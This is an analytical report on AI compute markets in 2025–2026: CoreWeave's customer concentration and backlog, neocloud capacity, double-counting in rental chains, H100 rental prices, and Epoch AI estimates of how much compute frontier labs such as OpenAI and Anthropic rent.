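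CoreWeave depends on very few customers. Its filings, as quoted in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, list every customer that accounts for at least 10% of revenue but identify only Microsoft by name.

| Customer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 35% | 62% | 67% |
| Customer B | 17% | 15% | under 10% |
| Customer C | 21% | under 10% | under 10% |

Microsoft's payments to CoreWeave rose from about $80 million in 2023 to about $3.4 billion in 2025. Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue was at its highest in 2025, but CoreWeave's backlog became much less concentrated that year. The largest customer made up 85% of the backlog at the start of the year and no more than 35% by September, according to Alpha Spread.

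The two trends are compatible because revenue comes from chips that are already running, while backlog reflects contracts signed more recently. Microsoft's agreement with CoreWeave dates from February 2023. In March 2025, OpenAI committed to pay up to $11.9 billion. That September, it committed up to another $6.5 billion and Meta committed up to $14.2 billion. If the backlog at the end of September included all these commitments, OpenAI accounted for about a third of it and Meta for about a quarter. So CoreWeave has moved from relying on one large technology company to relying on several. Under a rule on customer checks, it would have only a few such customers to identify, all of them well known.

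Those customers are also starting to pay for the buildings and chips in advance. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave took in $2.1 billion for services it had yet to deliver, more than its operating cash flow. Global Data Center Hub reports that CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Wheatley reports that its chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia to supply most of the capital it needs in 2027. A developer that pays for a cluster before it is built will presumably want to keep it for itself, so these prepayments should leave even less compute for others to rent.

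### Nebius, Nscale and the other neoclouds

The other neoclouds disclose less, and some are private companies. Air Street Press has collected figures for a few of their sites and orders. Voltage Park has 24,000 Hopper chips, IREN has ordered 50,000 of Nvidia's B300s, and Nscale has committed 200,000 GB300s to Microsoft. The Nscale commitment would equal about 500,000 H100e, more than Anthropic's Indiana campus had at the end of 2025, but as of July 2026 it had only been announced.

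Ownership figures allow a rough estimate for all neoclouds. CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100e on 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. If other neoclouds owned half of the 3.2 million H100e without a listed owner, and were running four-fifths of that half to allow for a one-quarter delay, they would add 1.3 million H100e. These would need about 1.4 gigawatts at CoreWeave's ratio of power to computing capacity.

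All the neoclouds together would then have been running about 2.1 million H100e on 2.2 gigawatts. This total depends most on the assumption that the other neoclouds owned half of the unlisted chips. If they owned a third, the total would be 1.6 million H100e, and if they owned 70%, it would be 2.6 million.

With the same delay, the four hyperscalers that have a cloud business were running about 9.6 million H100e, more than four times as much as the neoclouds. But they kept a large part of it for their own use, which the neoclouds mostly did not do. Google Cloud had half of Google's compute, about 2 million H100e, including the chips that run Gemini. The neoclouds together were therefore about as large as Google Cloud, and perhaps larger if one counts only what outside customers rent.

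They have probably gained ground in 2026. CoreWeave doubled its power in nine months, and if the others grew as fast, the group would have reached about 4.4 gigawatts by September. That estimate is plausible because Nvidia's sales to customers other than hyperscalers nearly tripled in a year. CoreWeave's capital spending is further evidence of the gain. It was $14.5 billion in the third quarter, or 28% of Alphabet's, although CoreWeave's revenue was only 12% of Google Cloud's.

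CoreWeave borrows heavily to do this, which makes its growth less secure. Its interest bill for the quarter was $846 million, more than twice its adjusted operating income. Wheatley reports that the yield on some of its bonds recently rose above 16%, and that its shares lost over 40% of their value in the month before the results. Alphabet can pay for far more of its data centres out of its profits.

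A large combined total also doesn't mean that many neoclouds could host a frontier training run. Finishing a run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days would take 88,000 H100s. The biggest CoreWeave cluster on Air Street Press's list of Hopper systems has 42,000 H200s, and Voltage Park has 24,000 chips. Newer sites are larger, but most of those on the list were still under construction or had only been announced.

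### Chains of rental

Microsoft is both CoreWeave's largest customer and one of its largest competitors, because it re-rents some neocloud capacity to its own customers. This makes it easy to count the same chip twice.

For example, a neocloud might own 100 chips and rent 60 to a hyperscaler and 40 to other customers. The hyperscaler might own 200 chips, keep 50 for its own products, and rent out the other 150 along with the 60 from the neocloud.

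| Seller | Chips it rents out | Chips it owns |
|---|---|---|
| Neocloud | 100 | 100 |
| Hyperscaler | 210 | 200 |
| Sum | 310 | 300 |

The two companies together rent out 310 chips, although they own only 300 and the hyperscaler keeps 50 of those for itself, leaving 250 for the final customers. The sum is 60 too high because both companies count the chips that the hyperscaler rents from the neocloud and rents out again. Revenue is also counted twice. If the neocloud charges the hyperscaler $2 an hour for a chip and the hyperscaler charges its customer $3, the companies together report $5 of revenue for each hour the customer uses the chip.

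The overlap between Azure's and CoreWeave's capacity is large. If Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's capacity matched its 67% share of revenue, it was renting about 520,000 of the 781,000 H100e that CoreWeave had running at the end of 2025. That would be equivalent to 15% of all the accelerators Microsoft itself owned. This estimate is rough, because Microsoft may pay different prices from other customers, and the revenue covers the whole year while the capacity is a year-end figure. Adding the two companies' capacity without subtracting the overlap would overstate the supply by up to about 520,000 H100e.

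To avoid this, an estimate has to count every chip at the same point in the chain. Air Street Press counts chips under the company that owns or operates them and ignores the tenants. Epoch AI does much the same in its ownership figures, but its separate estimates for frontier labs count chips under the lab that uses them. Either method works, but a table that mixes the two would have the same problem as the sum of 310.

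A neocloud may in turn lease its data centres from another company. CoreWeave says in its *2025 Annual Report* that it leases space in other companies' data centres and does not control how they operate, though it has begun to develop its own site in New Jersey. A developer might therefore rent from Microsoft, which rents from CoreWeave, which leases the building from a landlord. CoreWeave's customer is then Microsoft, so CoreWeave may not know whose model is on the chips. Microsoft would know, but the chips are not in its data centre.

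Meta owns a very large number of accelerators and rents more. Since late 2025 it has signed large deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Epoch AI expects it to use much more compute than it owns once the deals take full effect. Its master agreement with CoreWeave dates from December 2023, and Fortune named Meta among CoreWeave's customers in March 2025.

Meta's original CoreWeave commitment is about $2.3 billion a year if Meta spends it evenly up to December 2031, compared with capital spending of $72 billion in 2025. The deals with Google and Oracle add to the compute Meta rents, but it was still using mostly its own chips at the end of 2025. Some of the compute available to Meta's lab now comes from a cloud company that could be required to check it, which was barely true in 2024.

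### Reading revenue, backlog and market share

A cloud company's revenue doesn't show how much of the rented capacity was used for training and how much for inference. CoreWeave's revenue doesn't even show whether the chips were busy, because its committed contracts are mostly "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity.

Revenue can also grow faster than capacity. CoreWeave's revenue rose 42% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its power in operation went from about 1 gigawatt at the end of March to 1.5 at the end of June and 1.7 at the end of September, so its average power was about 28% higher in the third quarter than in the second. The other 11% or so must have come from higher prices and a different mix of products. Global Data Center Hub notes that CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast for the year but still expected to have just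 over 1.85 gigawatts in operation at the end of December.

Backlog is a poor measure of current supply because most of it is for capacity that doesn't exist yet. CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog equals about nine years of revenue at the latest quarter's rate. The company had about 2.9 gigawatts under contract that were not yet running, considerably more than it had in operation. A narrower measure of its contracts stood at $60.7 billion at the end of 2025. CoreWeave expected to earn 43% of that by the end of 2027, another 38% in the next two years, and the rest by the end of 2032. This schedule will slip if buildings are late. In 2025, a delay at one outside data-centre provider led CoreWeave to cut its planned capital spending for the year by about 40%.

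Announced clusters raise the same difficulty. Air Street Press counted about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips in operation in July 2026, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million announced. It concludes that under 5% of the chips it tracks are running. That percentage is a poor estimate for the whole market, however. Nvidia had already shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, so most working chips of that generation must be in places the index does not cover. Companies announce new projects long before they open, and hyperscalers rarely publish what is in an ordinary data centre.

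Cloud market share figures are an even worse guide to accelerators, since most of them compare total revenue. Google Cloud brought in about 11 times as much as CoreWeave in the third quarter of 2025. But at the end of that year, the accelerators assigned to Google Cloud had only about 2.6 times the computing power of CoreWeave's, and some of Google's were running Gemini. The rest of the revenue gap comes from products like storage, databases and office software, which need few or no accelerators. Amazon and Microsoft also have large businesses of this kind. CoreWeave has a small share of the cloud market but is one of the main places to rent a large cluster, so a regulator that chose which providers to cover by total cloud revenue could easily leave it out.

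## Rental prices and availability: what a new customer could get

Existing customers have committed to most of the capacity that cloud companies rent out, so a developer without a long contract has to look for what is left. Whether that is enough depends on how many chips the developer needs in one place, how long it needs them, and what terms providers offer.

### How many chips a training run needs

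An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a developer gets 40% of that speed and trains for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, each chip contributes:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing the size of a run by this figure gives the number of chips needed. Renting each chip for the 90 days costs $4,320 at $2 an hour.

| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Cost at $2 an hour |
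|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | $140 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 163,000 | $700 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | $1.4 billion |

Grok 4 was the largest known training run as of July 2026. The earlier figure of 88,000 H100s for a run of that size assumes 100 days of training with 8-bit arithmetic. That is twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so the 16-bit figure is more conservative.

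The largest training runs are probably bigger by now. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If that growth continued after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest run in December 2026 would use around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and need about 1.3 million H100s for 90 days. This is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any actual model, but it suggests that 10²⁷ FLOP is modest for today's frontier and that 10²⁶ is well behind it.

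Even 325,000 H100s would be 2% of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025. The world has plenty of chips for a newcomer's training run, but other customers are using them.

### Prices from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of H100 prices. The ranges cover the middle half of the prices it collected.

| Period | One-year contract, per hour | On demand, per hour |
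|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | no figure |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | no figure |
| April–June 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $3.90 |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 |
| April–June 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.50–3.00 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | sold out |

The midpoint of the one-year price fell by about a third between late 2023 and late 2024, and reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025. By April 2026 it was $2.40, 39% higher than in December. Epoch AI reported in May that prices across the whole industry had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

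Prices for later in 2026 come from other sources and don't continue the same series. On the trading platform Ornn, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month, as 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. In mid-October, an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices also vary between providers, from $1.38 to $12.29 an hour for an H100 in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). At $2.74, the 10²⁶ run would cost about $190 million instead of $140 million, which would hardly deter a developer that could afford the lower price.

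The rise matters more as evidence that providers had probably run out of spare capacity. Providers with idle chips tend to cut prices to rent them out, as they did in 2024 and much of 2025. Rents for a given chip also normally fall as faster chips arrive, and most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall once Blackwell chips were common. Total supply was growing too, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand was growing about tenfold.

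Prices don't show how many chips are still available. Providers usually set a fixed on-demand price and rarely change it, so when demand surges, the number of chips in use rises before the price does. From July 2025 to March 2026, on-demand H100s went from easy to rent to sold out, while SemiAnalysis' composite index of listed and contract prices stayed between $2.79 and $2.90.

### Availability and terms

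SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes attempts to rent chips in early 2026. On-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. Half of the providers SemiAnalysis approached for just 64 H100s or H200s had none available, and most had no chips of that generation coming off contract. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals and sells pricing data, so it has an interest in the market looking tight, but it was also trying to find these chips for real buyers.

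Chips do not necessarily become available to new customers when a rental contract ends. AI labs were renewing contracts for their older H100 and H200 clusters, in some cases for another four years, and some customers renewed at the price they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

Contract length is a further obstacle. Large neoclouds generally want a commitment of at least a year and prefer two or three. A developer that needs 32,500 H100s for 90 days would pay about $170 million at April's one-year contract rate, but a one-year minimum would raise the bill to about $680 million. Contracts of three months or more also typically require a quarter of the payment in advance.

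Most clusters big enough for a frontier run are in another part of the market, where AI labs sign four- or five-year contracts. SemiAnalysis describes deals of 50 or 100 megawatts and more, which it equates to about 24,000 to 48,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At roughly 2.5 H100e per chip, a 50-megawatt deal provides about 60,000 H100e, nearly twice what the 10²⁶ run needs.

By October 2026, short contracts cost much more per megawatt than long ones. CoreWeave was getting about $40 million a year per megawatt for contracts of three to six months, whereas five-year contracts at other companies worked out at $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At these rates, a 50-megawatt cluster would cost about $500 million for three months, or $2.4 billion to $4.7 billion for five years. It is unclear whether CoreWeave sells short contracts for clusters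 of that size.

Few providers publish how large a cluster they offer. According to IntuitionLabs, Amazon's P5 service supports clusters of up to 20,000 H100s or H200s. On the assumptions above, 20,000 H100s would need 146 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about four years for one of 10²⁷. Oracle advertises clusters of up to 65,536 H200s or 131,072 Blackwell chips. The Blackwell cluster would provide about 330,000 H100e, just enough for the 10²⁷ run. These figures are the most that each service is designed to support, and the provider may not have that many chips free.

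Amazon rents H100s for fixed periods through Capacity Blocks, and customers pay in advance. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists them at $5.97 per chip-hour. At that price, the 10²⁶ run would cost about $420 million if Amazon had enough H100s to rent.

A developer could instead wait for a new site. In August 2026, Nebius said it could already sell all its planned 2027 capacity if it wanted to, according to 智通财经's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026). It had just signed four contracts averaging over $1 billion each. So Nebius still had capacity to sell, but a newcomer would have been competing with customers signing contracts of that size and might have waited more than a year for the chips.

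A new customer would also have needed a lot of cash upfront. Customers' advance payments covered 50–60% of the capital spending behind the contracts Nebius signed in the second quarter. They covered more than 100% for contracts signed in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *Nebius第三季度客户预付款覆盖相关资本开支逾100% 2027年资本开支计划达400亿至450亿美元* (2026). On those terms, a new customer might have to pay for the entire cluster before using any of it.

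### Chips that came back in late 2026

The market loosened in November. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30–40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Information. The chief executive of Featherless AI, a smaller company, said it had leased Blackwell chips for three to five years at 20% below October's average price.

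One likely cause of the fall in rents is a new American rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in South-East Asian data centres. Suppliers can redirect those chips to the United States. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres have also reduced demand for chips. It is hard to tell how long the surplus will last. Rents fell from a very high level, and those for the B200 were still 48% higher than in late August, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

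SpaceX's offer is the best test of whether any of this capacity is large enough for a frontier developer. Parekh, citing a SemiAnalysis note to clients, reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering the chips to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below the market rate. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the cluster could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, at a cost of $540 million. A newcomer with that much money could train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without ordering a new data centre. A run the size of Grok 4's would take almost ten months in 16-bit arithmetic, or about six months in 8-bit at a third of peak speed.

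A new customer may not get the cluster, because Anthropic or Google could take it first. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says Anthropic is very likely to keep renting and wants far more compute, and that Google wants more too. Musk has an interest in making demand look strong, but SpaceX is unlikely to turn away an existing customer in favour of an unknown one.

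SpaceX has also cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its large customers pay. Musk confirmed the cut but said prices for large training clusters were still rising. If he is right, the new spare capacity is mostly in clusters too small for a frontier training run.

Combining several small clusters would be difficult. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. It then rented the site out. A very large cluster can thus reach the market unexpectedly when its owner has little use for it.

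Some customers are now also subletting chips. Brokers told The Information that AI start-ups were quietly renting out servers they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) describes one reseller as a well-known start-up with revenue of tens of millions of dollars a month. A cluster of 32,500 H100s would cost about $57 million a month at April's one-year price, so a start-up with that revenue is unlikely to have a whole cluster that large to spare. Even smaller sublets add another party that a customer check would have to trace.

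### Is open-market capacity at frontier scale close to nil?

In the spring of 2026, a new customer almost certainly could not have rented enough chips for a frontier-scale training run, since even 64 were hard to find. By December, whether they could depended on the size of the run. SpaceX's H200s would be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP, if they become available. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need a cluster six or seven times as large. Oracle advertises clusters of about that size, but there is no sign that it or anyone else could supply one to a new customer at short notice.

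Providers negotiate large contracts privately, which leaves an important gap in this evidence. A cloud company with 100,000 free chips would probably call its biggest customers before advertising the chips, and outsiders might hear about the deal months later or not at all. But a new customer might not hear about the chips either, so such capacity is only partly on the open market.

If a provider leased a cluster of 325,000 H100e for a few months to a developer with no earlier contract, and could deliver it within weeks, that single deal would show that frontier-scale capacity is available and that the inference is wrong. A fall in the price of large clusters would be weaker evidence, as would short contracts becoming nearly as cheap per month as five-year ones.

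Colossus 1 is the most likely source of such a deal. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX allows cancellation at 90 days' notice from early 2027, and Anthropic's executives have told analysts that it will not last beyond the middle of that year. The site holds about 300,000 H100e, enough for roughly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days if a developer could use all of it for one run. But Musk has said that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back, in which case a new customer might never get it.

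## Estimates of lab use: how much frontier developers rent

Frontier developers with long contracts rent far more compute than a new customer can. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their compute, together had about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 48% of the compute available to the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's chip-users dataset.

The dataset counts the chips each lab has for research, training and inference, whether or not they are busy. It leaves out chips that a lab's parent company rents to others or uses for unrelated work. Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026:

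| Developer | Median at end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | How it held most of its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent-owned |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent-owned |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |

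This reference calculated the 48% rented share because Epoch AI does not publish one. The medians add up to 6.13 million H100e, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for 2.93 million of that. DeepMind and Meta's lab account for 42%, and SpaceXAI for 10%.

The rented share could be as low as 30% if OpenAI and Anthropic were at the bottom of their intervals and the other three at the top, or as high as 64% if the reverse were true. These bounds are crude, because either one would require all five estimates to be badly wrong at once. If the errors are independent, a 90% interval for the share runs from just under 40% to the mid-50s.

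### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total compute over time. It gave the figures as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these figures into computing capacity, Epoch AI has to judge what they include and which chips OpenAI was using.

A data centre uses power for cooling as well as for its computing equipment. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI's power figures cover only the equipment. If they cover the whole building, they overstate the equipment's power by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, and OpenAI might have had only about a million H100e. After allowing for this, rounding and other errors, the median estimate of the equipment's power is 1,950 megawatts.

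An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, and networking and other equipment add about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. On the same basis, a GB200, a Blackwell chip with 2.53 times the H100's speed, draws 2,090 watts. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e of H100s or 1,210 H100e of GB200s. OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts could power 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100, or 2.4 million if every chip were a GB200.

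OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so it keeps its older chips as it adds new ones. Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling between half a quarter and two quarters earlier, to allow time for installation. It estimates a total of 1.74 million H100e, or about 890 per megawatt. Assuming a longer delay lowers the total because it means fewer Blackwell chips. The shift to newer chips explains why OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025 while its power only tripled.

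OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the estimate from power. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used these totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divided by rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, within 6% of the power estimate. If spending kept growing at the same rate through 2025, it reached about $25 billion a year by December. OpenAI would then have paid about $1.75 an hour per H100e, in line with one-year contract prices that autumn.

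The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate because OpenAI disclosed its power figure for that date, whereas a year's spending has to be converted into a year-end rate.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has not published a comparable series. The main figure for its compute comes from OpenAI, a competitor with an interest in making its own lead look large. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses that figure with a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. When reporters asked Anthropic about an OpenAI investor memo on the two companies' compute, it pointed them to its finance chief's remarks on a new deal for about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, according to Quartz (2026).

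The conversion to H100e also differs, because Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs. TPUs and Nvidia chips deliver similar computing capacity per megawatt, but Trainium2 delivers about a quarter less. With Trainium2 at about half of Anthropic's power, the fleet averages 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share of power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

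Spending data suggest a lower figure. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although according to the memo it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. If Anthropic also had 42% of OpenAI's computing capacity, it had about 730,000 H100e, which is below the low end of Epoch AI's interval. This estimate may be too low, because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's, and Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and paid for only a few months of it.

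Evidence about Anthropic's chips supports the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2 at two Amazon campuses alone. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using over a million Trainium2 chips, or more than 650,000 H100e. The model implies about 820,000 of these chips four months earlier, which is plausible because Amazon was still adding them. If Anthropic's total were 730,000 H100e, very little of it could come from the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rents.

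### DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

For DeepMind and Meta's lab, the hardest part is estimating how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier AI. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of these were running and that 46% of the running chips were used for DeepMind or its models, which gives 1.58 million H100e.

The 46% is based on Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, and on two estimates by Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half, mainly to run Gemini for businesses, and 57% of the other half. It keeps the 35% fairly low because Google probably sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic did, and Anthropic was probably using under a million H100e to serve all its customers.

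The evidence on the other half comes partly from Alphabet's accounts, where "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research, came to $16.8 billion in 2025. That is not far below OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development costs. Google also pays much less for the same computing capacity, because it designs its own TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI takes these facts as weak evidence that DeepMind had around a million H100e for research and development.

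SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training and research use about 40% of Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with the even split between cloud and everything else, because it would leave only 10% of the total for other internal uses, including Gemini's consumer products, search and advertising. DeepMind's share of Google's compute could plausibly be between a third and two-thirds.

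Meta has a similar problem, because it uses a large part of its compute for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. These systems support an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year. Early in 2025, Meta said most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but this does not show how it divides its chips. Suppose 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% went to the core business, including all of the 30% not spent on AI. Recommenders would then account for only 21% of capital spending, or 30% of AI spending.

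Industry analysts estimated that recommender systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs in mid-2025, before the company's hiring drive for its frontier lab. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the lab uses about half, with a range of 33 to 80%, though it calls its reasoning "vibe-sy". At the median, the lab would be using about 890,000 H100e of the chips Meta owns.

It also adds a median of 91,000 H100e that Meta rented, but includes a 25% chance that Meta's new cloud deals were supplying nothing by the end of the year. The publicly reported deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius total about $7 billion to $8 billion a year once in full effect. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $1.34 an hour, that would rent 600,000 to 680,000 H100e. Meta's lab could therefore become one of the larger renters without giving up any of the chips Meta owns.

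The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain of the five, because the company has stated how many chips it installed at Colossus. The Colossus sites had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and smaller sites and rented chips added roughly 61,000, for a total of about 615,000. The documentation gives a total of 635,000 because it allows for a one-in-three chance that part of another cluster was already running. Using that number would change the rented share by less than a percentage point.

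### How much the rented share depends on the assumptions

Changing one assumption at a time moves the 48% estimate by a few percentage points. Each row below starts from the published medians, so the changes are not cumulative.

| Change | Rented share |
|---|---|
| Count chips rented by Meta and SpaceXAI as well | 50% |
| Give Anthropic 42% of OpenAI's compute, in line with its spending | 44% |
| Assume that 4 million of Google's H100e were running, not 3.4 million | 46% |
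| Remove chips that cloud companies use to sell Anthropic's models | 47% |
| Add chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models | 51% |
| Add 500,000 H100e for Chinese labs, none of it rented | 44% |
| Add 500,000 H100e for Chinese labs, all of it rented | 52% |

The Google row reflects a difference between two Epoch AI publications. The May 2026 analysis assumed a one-quarter delay between sale and operation, while the September model's median allows for a somewhat longer delay. If 4 million were running, DeepMind would have about 1.84 million and would probably be ahead of OpenAI.

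The table has two rows on cloud companies' sales of AI models because Anthropic and OpenAI account for these sales differently. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell its models, and counts all the revenue as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's chips and counted only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so it includes the chips used for these sales in its total for Anthropic but not in its total for OpenAI.

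The estimate of Anthropic's part is based on the $360 million that Anthropic paid its cloud partners as their share of 2025 revenue. That payment suggests that sales through those partners were about $1 billion and that this part is about 10% of Anthropic's compute. For OpenAI, the table adds 25%, the central figure from Epoch AI's May analysis.

The figure of 500,000 H100e for Chinese labs is only an illustration, because Epoch AI has no estimates for them. Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and used them for many things besides frontier AI. Some Chinese developers rent their compute. MiniMax uses only cloud services for research and development, and Z.ai seems to rely mainly on outside suppliers. Large Chinese technology companies have their own data centres, so Chinese labs probably include both renters and owners.

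### Whether the rented share has risen

Epoch AI's documentation gives estimates for all five labs at the end of 2024. These estimates rely more on guesswork than those for 2025, especially for DeepMind and Meta.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8-fold |
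| Meta's frontier lab | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0-fold |
| Total | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | 4.2-fold |
| Held by OpenAI and Anthropic | 41% | 48% | |

The medians rise by seven percentage points, but much of the rise depends on how one estimates OpenAI's compute. Estimating it from spending instead of power in both years gives 45% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Anthropic's figure for the end of 2024 already comes from dividing spending, at a rate of $3.58 billion a year, by $1.95 an hour. DeepMind's figure assumes it had 44% of Google's running compute, which Epoch AI calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". The rented share probably rose in 2025, but the data are also consistent with no change.

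For 2023, the documentation gives a figure only for OpenAI, which had about 103,000 H100e at the end of the year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure that year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). If its spending grew steadily to the $2.5 billion reported for 2024, it had reached an annual rate of about $1 billion by December 2023, enough to rent roughly 40,000 H100s at the one-year contract prices of the time. We can't calculate a rented share from these numbers without comparable estimates for DeepMind and Meta.

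As of early December 2026, Epoch AI had not added newer estimates to the dataset, but other evidence suggests that the rented share rose during the year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in all of 2025.

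Anthropic's spending probably overstates how much compute it gained, because it paid significantly higher prices for short-term compute than under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's amended prospectus, which attributes $5.0 billion of third-quarter compute to short-term commitments.

SpaceX's decision to rent out chips also raises the rented share without any new construction. If SpaceX had already been renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic at the end of 2025, the share would have been 52% instead of 48%. SpaceXAI still had around 1.1 million H100e of its parent's chips in mid-2026, and SpaceX agreed to rent about another 280,000 H100e to Google from October.

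Forecasts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's power suggest that their compute would roughly quadruple during 2026. If DeepMind's and Meta's compute tripled, in line with the world total, and SpaceXAI's stayed at 1.1 million, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share would be about 57% at the end of the year. If DeepMind's and Meta's compute also quadrupled, the share would be 51%. Neither share includes the compute that Meta rents.

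### The five labs' share of the world's compute

The five developers were probably using less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to install, 16 million H100e were running, and the five developers had 6.13 million of them, or 38%. OpenAI had about 11%.

The result is sensitive to that delay because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. With a two-quarter delay, 6.13 million would be 51% of a world total of about 12 million.

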